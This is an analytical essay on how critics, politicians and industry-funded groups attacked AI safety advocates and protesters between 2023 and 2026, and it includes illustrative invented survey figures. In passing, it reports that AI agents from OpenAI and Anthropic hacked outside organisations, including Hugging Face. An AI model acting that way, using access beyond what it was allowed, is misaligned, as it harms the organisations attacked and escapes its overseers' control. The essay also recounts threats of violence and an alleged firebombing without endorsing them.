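In her December 2023 Techdirt article *2023*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, traced that year's pause letter to the founders and funders of the Future of Life Institute. She also published a tally that put effective altruist funding of the "AI existential risk" field at half a billion dollars. By November 2025 her figure had passed $1 billion, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Weiss-Blatt named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest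 source, and listed Skype's co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum's creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried among the others. Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors before his fraud conviction.

Weiss-Blatt's billion-dollar figure covers research on existential risk as well as efforts to persuade people of it. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) gives a separate figure of $336 million for Open Philanthropy's grants to research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A grant to a university laboratory can make a concern more respectable, but it doesn't place an aide in a Senate office. The amount donors spent on political influence is therefore probably much smaller than Weiss-Blatt's figure. Her point about the concentration of funding is harder to dismiss.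 Someone at Open Philanthropy has written of hoping for several more funders of its size in this area, which acknowledges that there were too few.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, took up her research in a post on X that November. He called the network a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and said its "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. As evidence, he cited polling in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with only 39 per cent in the United States.

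The polling is poor evidence for his claim because China and the United States differ in press freedom, economic history and much else besides the presence of effective altruist donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) mentions a study that also found voters cared more about job losses and deepfakes than about catastrophe. If the donors had bought public opinion, voters' concerns would probably be closer to their own.

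The charge became somewhat more plausible in 2026, when safety groups started signing up online content creators to spread warnings (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A poll that September found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. By then, though, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and AI executives were issuing their own warnings, so the donors were not solely responsible for public concern.

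Open Philanthropy replied mildly to Sacks, saying that technology had greatly improved human life, that AI also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders of both parties agreed. Adelstein replied more sharply that there is no reason to doubt a risk is serious just because some rich people agree that it is.

Weiss-Blatt had counted groups that wanted moratoriums on advanced AI, so her subject included the protesters' demand. But she described the field as "top down" rather than a grassroots movement. Unpaid people marching on a Saturday don't fit that description easily, so a critic who believes it has to ignore them or show that somebody is paying them.

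### OpenAI's subpoenas

In October 2025, OpenAI raised similar suspicions about different donors. Elon Musk had sued the company for straying from its nonprofit mission, and Encode, a tiny nonprofit that had helped draft the California AI safety law SB 53, had filed a brief supporting his case. OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents, to Encode and six other nonprofits that had criticised it. Zeff reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained that he found it suspicious that several organisations had opposed the company's restructuring, and wanted to know who funded them and whether they were coordinating. In a post that Fortune (2025) quotes, he also complained that Encode had not "fully disclosed" its funding, and asked whether it was working with OpenAI's commercial competitors.

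The suspected funders here were Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rather than Moskovitz. thezvi's *OpenAI #15* quotes a report that the subpoena to Encode sought the group's communications with both men and any documents about Musk's part in founding it. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that no such documents existed, and wrote in a post quoted by The Decoder that Musk did not fund the group and had never spoken to it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs another safety nonprofit, pointed out that much of the field was also critical of Musk's own AI company. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem "great".

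One recipient said that OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist and congressional office his group had talked to about the restructuring. A staffer who thinks his name may end up in a company's court file has a reason to avoid meeting the group again, whatever he thinks of it. It is not known whether any staffer did so. The effect on the nonprofits is better documented, since many of their leaders would speak to Zeff only anonymously, for fear of retaliation.

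### Leading the Future's adverts

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Koltai (2026) reports in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that the PAC received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. The PAC's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress.

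Leading the Future used the funding charge against Bores. Its first advert, quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*, claimed that groups "funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" were backing him. *The Industry That Shared SBF's Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that industry committees were still linking Bores to Bankman-Fried's 2022 donor network in March 2026. By May, Leading the Future was alleging more backers. Its spokesman Josh Vlasto told Nguyen (2026), in *AI tried to bury this politician*, that Bores was "bought and sold" by Anthropic, its investors, "the Effective Altruist community" and a network of "dark money" groups.

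This was not the super PAC's usual message. It had planned from the start to advertise on subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns by Leading the Future's network and its pro-regulation rivals, and found that the adverts often didn't mention AI.

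Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, although super PACs on the safety side spent $19 million for him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, according to Fortune (2026). It is hard to say what effect the Bankman-Fried line of attack had. Bores's campaign had claimed that its own polling showed voters warming to him after they heard attacks on him, but it had an interest in saying so. In his victory speech, Lasher distanced himself from AI company money on both sides, promising to take no cues from "the two big AI companies" that had spent money on the race.

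The adverts were aimed at voters, but other legislators could see them too. Vlasto said openly that Bores was only the first target. Legislators who trust a safety group may still avoid it if its donors could be used against them in an advert.

The closest thing to a protester in this campaign may have been fictional. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, link Leading the Future's sister group, Build American AI, to an X account called "Jonathan Doomer", supposedly run by a man who had quit his job to warn people about AI. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that the account used violent language and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies' headquarters. If the link is right, people working for the industry wanted to make safety advocates look unhinged, and chose to do it with a fictional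 character rather than footage of a real march.

### Effective altruism as a term of abuse

In September 2026, Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism by name, mostly for its beliefs and its manner. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the military. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called its ideology "dangerous". A White House memo said that effective altruists would save "shrimp over families", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Both articles connect the attacks to recent warnings about AI, the loudest of which came from AI executives and researchers. Forlini sees the attacks as an attempt to discredit public anxiety before it leads to legislation.

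Other critics focused on funding. In a post that drew nearly five million views, the writer Kevin Bass claimed that Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic helped fund METR, a nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic's models. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without vouching for it. Moskovitz replied that his foundation owned all the shares and that he did not personally benefit from them, and Berger said they had not gone to Coefficient Giving. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traced the donors behind "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research.

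Berger, who still runs the organisation under its new name, has accepted part of the criticism. He told the news site Semafor in 2026 that the name "effective altruism" "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point", though he defended the goal behind it. He also insisted that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports both remarks. He did not say what the baggage was, but some of it is older than any pause protest. AFP dates the worst damage to the movement from the collapse of FTX in 2022.

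| Date | Attack | What it named | Protest or pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Critics in Politico's Horizon investigation | Open Philanthropy's grants, fellows' salaries, links to AI companies | None |
| Turn of 2024 | Researchers in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* | Donors' hold on research, repetition, cultish manners | A pause, as a policy |
| October 2025 | Kwon and OpenAI's subpoenas | Undisclosed funding, possible links to Musk and Meta | None |
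| November 2025 | Sacks, using Weiss-Blatt's research | "Propaganda money" from effective altruists | Moratoriums, as a policy |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Leading the Future, against Bores | Bankman-Fried, later Anthropic and effective altruists | None |
| September 2026 | Hegseth and Michael | Rhetoric and ideology | None |
| September 2026 | Bass, in Protos | Moskovitz's Anthropic shares and METR | None |
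| Autumn 2026 | The Stanford Review | Donors behind an open letter | A slowdown, as a policy |

### The donor that protesters and insiders share

A critic could connect the marchers with the lobbyists through the Future of Life Institute, which funds both. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the institute is PauseAI's largest single funder. It also lobbies Congress and helps fund Encode. According to Weiss-Blatt, it gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk.

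This money does not reach every inside group. The big grants to Horizon, RAND and the Georgetown centre came from Open Philanthropy, while the Future of Life Institute has drawn on Musk's foundation and a cryptocurrency donation that Weiss-Blatt values at $665 million. An official who traced PauseAI's funding would find a link to Encode well before finding one to Horizon. Some groups, such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, have had money from both Open Philanthropy and the institute. Goldman describes the institute as funding PauseAI, but PauseAI US, which organises many of the American protests, is a separate organisation.

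None of the critics in the table seems to have used this link to blame inside groups for the protests. Weiss-Blatt was best placed to do so, because she had spent years mapping the donors and had followed PauseAI and Stop AI closely. When Goldman asked her about the two protest groups in April 2026, after the attack on Altman's home, she blamed their talk of imminent extinction. The Stanford Review named the Future of Life Institute as a backer of Encode, but its account of Encode's donors did not extend to PauseAI. OpenAI also subpoenaed the institute, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, but the company's stated interest was in Musk.

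PauseAI was tiny in 2023, which partly explains this silence. A critic who wanted to show that billionaires had captured Washington gained nothing by adding that one of them also funded a few protesters. That explanation is weaker for 2026, when the marches were bigger and a critic could have attacked the shared donor in one extra sentence.

American politicians have made this kind of argument about other groups. In June 2026, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign money lay behind campaigns against data centres and AI development, according to Fox News' *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*. The article concerned Neville Roy Singham, a businessman living in Shanghai, and the protest groups he finances, including the antiwar organisation CodePink. Singham's network has no evident connection with effective altruism, and the article does not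 list PauseAI or any AI safety organisation among the groups involved.

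## Attacks on predictions of extinction and on ties to AI companies

Critics have also called AI safety advocates' warnings of extinction baseless and frightening, and said that such warnings help the AI companies that issue them. Many critics make both charges at once, but whether a warning is true doesn't depend on who profits from it. An inside group could therefore convince a senator that AI is dangerous without making him any less sure that its proposals would benefit Anthropic.

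### Yudkowsky's article in Time

When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in Time magazine that six months was far too short. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had spent 20 years trying to get the industry to take the danger seriously. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, a cap on computing power that would fall over time, and the tracking of every GPU sold (GPUs are the chips companies use to train AI). He wrote that "everyone will die" if the world went ahead.

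The lines on enforcement drew the most criticism. Yudkowsky argued that governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He ranked preventing extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of such an exchange. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* quoted the sentence about the airstrike.

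Henshall reported in Time that the article came up at a White House press briefing, and that Yudkowsky later appeared on the podcast of Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from Texas. Such attention doesn't necessarily mean respect, and one reader compared the clip of the briefing to *Don't Look Up*, a film about leaders who ignore a warning that a comet will hit the Earth. But Crenshaw invited Yudkowsky on to his show despite the talk of airstrikes.

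Some people in AI safety reacted to *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* much as others later reacted to the protests. On a forum for effective altruists, one commenter thought the article's proposal would fail and expected that "we lose credibility" as a result, which would make it harder to work with people who sympathised with safety research but wanted to use AI. PauseAI had not yet held a protest, so this fear was entirely about the message.

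Others in the discussion were less worried. One sent the article to four friends outside the field. One friend thought it made sense to slow AI development drastically, and another wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought. Another commenter argued that so many people were now warning about AI that Yudkowsky could lose credibility without damaging everyone else's. Another worry was that if a few years passed and nothing very bad happened, people might decide that the "doomsayers" had overreacted and stop listening.

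### Airstrikes, cults and failed forecasts

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm later helped to fund Leading the Future, published the best-known attack on the warnings on 6 June 2023. He was bothered that officials were listening to them, and said he wrote the attack because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

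In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) described the demands of AI's critics as ranging from a ban on development "all the way up to military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". He linked to Yudkowsky's article without quoting it and exaggerated its position, since Yudkowsky had asked governments to accept some risk of nuclear war, not to start one. He then wrote that the position of AI's "true believers" in general was "already calling for physical violence". The writer Alan Jacobs, in notes on the essay, objected that Yudkowsky was hardly a typical critic of AI. Insiders had feared that one radical would discredit everyone who shares his concern, and Andreessen's essay fits that fear, but he was drawing on a magazine article rather than a protest.

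Andreessen also called AI risk a cult, compared it to apocalyptic movements throughout Western history, and mentioned Bankman-Fried among its wealthy donors. His more serious objection was that the believers offered no testable hypothesis and could not say how anyone would know that danger was near. It is fair to ask for both, but nobody can test a prediction of extinction by waiting to see whether it comes true, and the same objection would apply to any unprecedented catastrophe.

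Andreessen's account of the doomers does not mention PauseAI, whose first protest had drawn five people two weeks earlier. He did complain that "activist groups" paid people to attack AI, but his links in that passage led to Stanford University, the Brookings Institution, the Washington Post and a podcast by the Center for Humane Technology, none of which was known for street protests. Later that year, he opened his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by complaining about pessimism towards technology in general, including claims that it takes jobs and ruins the environment.

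Sacks attacked the forecasts in August 2025, before he turned to the safety groups' donors. He posted that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", as Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*. He argued that the leading models performed about equally well and kept overtaking one another, contrary to the prediction that one model would suddenly start improving itself and leave every rival behind. He said open-source models offered most of the capability at a fraction of the cost. He also said AI still needed people to prompt it and check its work, and was "still at zero" at setting its own objectives. He thought predictions of mass unemployment were overhyped too.

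Sacks was answering a story about a sudden takeover by a single system. Close competition in 2025 does not refute every prediction of extinction, because someone can expect disaster from several competing systems or from one that nobody has built yet. Still, his post fits the forum commenter's fear that people would stop listening if nothing terrible happened soon. If alarming predictions hurt inside groups' standing in this way, the damage would build up over years, even without protests.

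Both men also used "doomer" broadly. Andreessen applied it to people worried about hate speech and lost jobs, and Sacks included forecasts of unemployment. An official who picked up the word from either of them may not have been thinking of protesters, or even of extinction.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen based his charge that the warnings serve AI companies on economists' account of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists publicly made the moral case for the ban because they sincerely believed that drink was destroying society. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the ban removed their legal competitors.

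In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear extinction, and the bootleggers are the heads of AI companies, who would make more money if the government approved a few suppliers and shut out startups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the banks shaped the law and ended up larger.

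As Andreessen acknowledges, the argument works even if the Baptists are right, so more evidence of AI's dangers does not answer it. An inside group has to show that a particular rule would not protect the companies it is meant to restrain, which means arguing about thresholds, exemptions and costs.

Andreessen weakens the argument when he adds that some of the Baptists are really bootleggers because they are "paid to be doomers". A researcher who lives on grants has an interest in keeping people worried, but she gets no share of a cartel's profits. Andreessen's standard would make anyone who earns a living by studying a danger suspect. Jacobs also pointed out that the Stanford researchers Andreessen linked to already had jobs there and had found many benefits in AI as well as causes for concern.

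Protesters can more credibly deny working for the AI industry than most lobbyists can. They have no AI product to sell, and they march against OpenAI and Anthropic. An official who suspects that safety advocates are a front for Anthropic might trust them more after seeing some of them protest outside its office. But a follower of Andreessen could reply that obviously sincere people make the best cover, and that Anthropic may welcome the rules the protesters demand even if it dislikes the protests.

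### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, Sacks directed this argument at a single company, Anthropic. He posted on X that it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an established company shapes the rules to suit itself and keep rivals out. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

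He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had first delivered it as a speech at an AI safety conference in Berkeley. Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*) and called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Zeff, who was in the audience, thought the speech was sincere and said a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't make an enemy of the federal government.

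Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2025), gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, without naming Sacks. He wrote that SB 53, the California safety law that Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also argued that harming startups would make no sense because Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of them. He said Anthropic preferred a single federal standard to state laws but could not wait for Congress.

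Suppose, for illustration, that complying with a safety law costs any company $7 million a year. Without the exemption, that would be 70 per cent of the revenue of a startup earning $10 million, but only 0.1 per cent of the $7 billion a year that Anthropic was then earning, so the law would protect Anthropic from small rivals, as Sacks feared. With the exemption, the startup would pay nothing. But a company earning just over $500 million would pay 1.4 per cent of its revenue, 14 times Anthropic's share, so a mid-sized rival would still be at a disadvantage.

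Amodei therefore has a good answer on startups. Sacks's claim about the states is also doubtful, because the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Anthropic had opposed the ban, but the vote suggests states' power to regulate AI had support well beyond one company. Neither point settles Anthropic's motives, since a company can help write a fair law and still hope to gain from a reputation for caution.

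Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. That month the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Amodei responded that the company tried to make proposals that would slow the largest AI companies and help smaller ones. Sacks then warned against a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. He predicted long queues of models awaiting approval and said that China would not accept the same constraints. Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, covers the dispute and Baker's complaint that Amodei's warnings had fuelled the public's dislike of AI, which had fed opposition to data centres across the country.

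The charge against Anthropic, a company, can extend to inside groups that support the same laws. Encode helped draft SB 53, and Anthropic was the only major laboratory to endorse it. Anyone who believes Anthropic wanted the law to crush its competitors has a reason to distrust Encode too, whether or not money ever passed between them. According to Zeff, in the same week as Sacks's post, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, called safety organisations out of touch and told them to talk to "people in the real world using, selling, adopting AI". That is a clear sign of low standing with one important official, but Zeff reports no complaint from him about demonstrations.

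### Republicans and the executives' warnings

In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations, the heads of both companies called for slower AI development. Several Republicans suspected a business motive. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he had heard "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies". Rent-seeking means using political influence, rather than a better product, to gain income. Cruz thought the companies wanted the government to lock in their dominance, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026).

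Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, people often asked him to regulate them, which he took to mean "I don't want any competition". Ted Budd of North Carolina asked whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products". Budd saw no need to slow down while China did not, though he wanted the companies to concentrate on safety. None of the three mentioned protesters in these remarks. This is only weak evidence that they did not care about the marches, because they were discussing warnings from the industry.

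Members of the House made similar complaints. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (Prior, 2026) quotes Brad Knott of North Carolina, who distrusted big businesses that "want to leverage big government to suppress competition". Troy Downing of Montana saw "a false sense of urgency" and said that anyone "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work at their own company. President Trump called the idea that AI threatened humanity "a HOAX". The article does not mention protesters.

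Downing's challenge resembles one the protesters had already made. Stop the AI Race had been asking the head of each laboratory to promise to pause if the others did. The protesters asked for a joint promise because an executive can reasonably answer that stopping alone would let a rival take the lead. OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks that summer. Scott came even closer to a protester's argument when he said that people with families "shouldn't be building something that's going to kill your family".

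Suspicion of the companies came from the left as well as from Republicans. RedState's conservative opinion piece *OpenAI and Anthropic Run a Crisis Psyop to Force the Government* (2026) claimed that the chief executives wanted to corner the market. From the left, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested that the companies might want a slowdown because they were spending money so quickly. The theories all attribute hidden motives to the executives but otherwise conflict, since a company that wants to sell more security products would not obviously want to slow its spending.

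Cruz's statements show that a politician can accept warnings about AI while distrusting the people who profit from them. About two weeks before his remark on rent-seeking, he said on the television programme *The View* that AI was "scary stuff". He also hoped for progress on Senator Amy Klobuchar's bill to require developers to test their models with government experts, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. He had read and found extremely worrying the posts in which Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and warned of extinction, according to Libertatea's *Avertismentul care îngrozește omenirea*. If Cruz meant what he said both times, talk of extinction did not put him off when it came from a researcher leaving the industry.

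That is bad for inside groups with ties to AI labs and fairly good for those without them. It may also be good for protesters, since they have no commercial motive, but nobody seems to have asked Cruz about them.

### Was it the message or the march?

Protesters and lobbyists make the same prediction of extinction. A critic who mocks the prediction without mentioning protests may still have them in mind, or may have found it easier to mock after seeing people chant it. If so, counting only the attacks that name protesters will understate the damage the protests did.

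This is unlikely to explain the attacks of 2023 and 2025. In 2023, Andreessen was reacting to press coverage and alarm in Washington, when hardly anyone had seen a pause protest. In 2025, Sacks was responding to Clark's essay when he attacked Anthropic. Both men attacked statements from articles and speeches, and neither repeated a protest slogan.

The objection is stronger for 2026. Protesters marched on AI companies in San Francisco in March, in July and on 17 September, the day before Prior's article appeared. Trump's "HOAX" attacks the prediction of extinction itself, whoever makes it, and he could have seen that prediction on a placard as easily as in an executive's essay. But Coxon's resignation and the hacking incidents received far more attention in Washington than a few dozen marchers did, so the marches probably explain little of what Republicans said that month.

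Researchers testing how congressional staff react to news reports of a march could also vary the lobbyist's message, to measure its effect separately. Half the staff would read that he wants safety tests for AI, and the other half that he wants them because he predicts extinction. Half of each group would first see a report of a march against extinction, and the rest would see an unrelated report. The table gives invented results.

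| Staff willing to meet the lobbyist (invented figures) | No march in the news | March in the news |
|---|---|---|
| He asks for safety tests | 60% | 58% |
| He also predicts extinction | 45% | 40% |

The lobbyist's prediction costs him 15 points without any march, and the march costs him 2 points if he makes no prediction. If the two effects simply added up, a lobbyist who predicts extinction would fall 17 points to 43 per cent after a march. He falls to 40. The extra 3 points are the damage that the objection describes, in which the march makes the lobbyist's own prediction harder to take seriously:

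(40 − 45) − (58 − 60) = −3

With 1,000 staff divided equally among the four versions, the standard error of the 15-point effect would be about 4 points, so the researchers could be confident that the prediction did harm. The standard error of the extra 3 points from the march would be about 6 points, so they could not distinguish that effect from chance. Reducing that standard error to 1.5 points would take about 17,000 staff. An experiment in Congress could therefore detect a large effect of the message but would probably miss a small additional effect of the march.

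Researchers can also make rougher comparisons using real events. If marches damage inside groups by making talk of extinction look ridiculous, groups that mention extinction should lose some meetings with officials after a march, while groups that never mention it should keep theirs. If officials dislike the protests themselves, they should react about as badly to marches over jobs or data centres.

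Officials may object to the demand to stop building AI even if they have never heard a prediction of extinction or seen a protest. When Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, presented a bill on "rogue" AI agents in September 2026, he stressed that it "isn't about stopping AI", as Prior reports. He was distancing the bill from moratoriums that some states had placed on AI infrastructure. An inside group that asks for a pause in a private meeting may meet the same objection.

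## Attacks that pointed to activists, before and after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home

Some critics blamed activists at the end of 2025, after a founder of Stop AI allegedly threatened to murder people at OpenAI. They did so again in April 2026, when it emerged that the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home had posted on the forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI. These episodes are the strongest evidence that activists can damage inside groups' standing, because critics named the activists and a White House adviser joined in blaming them. But both involve threats or violence, which PauseAI forbids and most people who march for a pause have had nothing to do with.

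### Stop AI's break with PauseAI

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were involved in PauseAI but fell out with it because they wanted it to take up civil disobedience, which it rejects. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, told Goldman. They started Stop AI in 2024, inspired by the disruptive climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. It remained tiny. Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* cites a count of four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers.

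In September and October 2024, members of Stop AI blocked the road outside OpenAI's San Francisco office once and the office's entrance twice. In February 2025 they barricaded the doors, and police cut the chains and arrested three people for trespassing. Reichstadter later spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office. A jury trial of four members began in October 2025.

On 3 November, a member of the defendants' legal team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Stop AI said it wanted the jury to ask him about the threat of extinction. It was the subpoena that made national headlines, although serving one is legal, unlike chaining a door shut.

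Kirchner disappeared on 21 November, the day of a court hearing in the case. Earlier that week he had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, who had refused to give him access to its funds. Callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". OpenAI told staff to shelter in place, take off their badges when they left and avoid clothes with the company's logo. Stop AI said it had expelled Kirchner, informed the police and warned the security teams of the major AI companies. A judge issued a warrant for his arrest, and in April 2026 he was still missing.

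### What critics made of the threat

In December 2024, Weiss-Blatt had already asked on Twitter whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber". After Kirchner vanished, she collected the founders' statements for Techdirt. Reichstadter had written in 2024 that if people treated AI developers with proper caution, many "would have a bullet put through their head". Kirchner had said on a podcast that a criminal record doesn't matter to people who expect to be dead soon. Its host, John Sherman, deleted the episode and publicly begged Kirchner not to use violence, saying it would have "terrible consequences for the movement".

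In a footnote, she warned readers not to confuse Stop AI with PauseAI or with ControlAI, another campaign group. She wrote that Stop AI, unlike the rest of the field, did not depend on money from effective altruist billionaires. She also quoted posts in which Stop AI's account swore at the Center for AI Safety and called Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, a "pro-extinction murderer". Anyone who read that far would find it hard to see Stop AI as the inside groups' protest arm.

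However, her main argument was about a belief they all share. She wrote that talk of "imminent doom" creates conditions in which vulnerable people can become dangerous. She quoted an essay that blamed Yudkowsky and other extreme figures for setting the tone, and she called the Zizians a "murder cult" of doomers. That argument also applies to a lobbyist who predicts extinction in a Senate office, even if he has never met anyone from Stop AI and wants it to disband.

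Activists can harm inside groups in this way, although insiders usually describe a different risk. They feared that an official would mistake the activists for their allies, whereas Weiss-Blatt treated the activists as evidence of what the insiders' own prediction does to people. An inside group can correct the official's mistake by pointing out that it has no connection with Stop AI, but that doesn't answer Weiss-Blatt's charge. Without Kirchner, though, Weiss-Blatt would have had alarming quotations but no emergency at OpenAI to connect them to.

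She cited the November lockdown again when Goldman interviewed her the following April, and an opinion writer then repeated her remark.

### The attack and the case against Moreno-Gama

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Within about an hour, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, was at OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt, and officials have not said whether Altman was at home.

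California prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, which carry penalties from 19 years to life. Federal prosecutors charged him with possession of an unregistered firearm, with a maximum of 10 years, and damage and destruction of property by means of explosives, with a maximum of 20. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) quotes US attorney Craig Missakian promising to treat the attack as "an act of domestic terrorism". According to the authorities, Moreno-Gama was carrying a document that warned of humanity's "impending extinction", discussed killing Altman, and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

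He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI and had acted in a mental health crisis, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). The two sides then argued over his medical records. Courthouse News reports that a prosecutor complained that most of the text in a doctor's report was blacked out, and that Ward said the defendant had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February.

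By July, Ward was describing his condition at the time of the attack as acute psychosis. Rodríguez (2026), in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court*, reports that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which can replace prosecution with treatment, but that the defence was not seeking it for now. At the 8 July hearing, the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

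Investigators also considered whether he had help. In June, San Francisco police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout two days before the attack, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). They didn't know who she was, so they couldn't say whether she had any connection with a protest group.

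### His contact with the two groups

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's Discord chat server, which was open to anyone, about two years before the attack. He posted 34 messages, or about one every three weeks. PauseAI said that none of them explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous". On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Campaigners often use similar language before a petition or a march.

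His contact with Stop AI was briefer and more worrying. He introduced himself on its public forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The group says it told him yes and he stopped posting. Both groups said he had never been a member. Elmore added that the Discord server was separate from the channels her American organisation used, and that he had never got far enough in the joining process to have an official role.

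The groups supplied most of these facts themselves and had strong reasons to play down the contact. But Weiss-Blatt, who had no wish to protect them, also read some of his Discord posts. According to *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026), she concluded that he had gone through "a long radicalization process" shaped by talk of existential risk. She was accusing the groups of spreading a frightening idea, not of planning or encouraging an attack.

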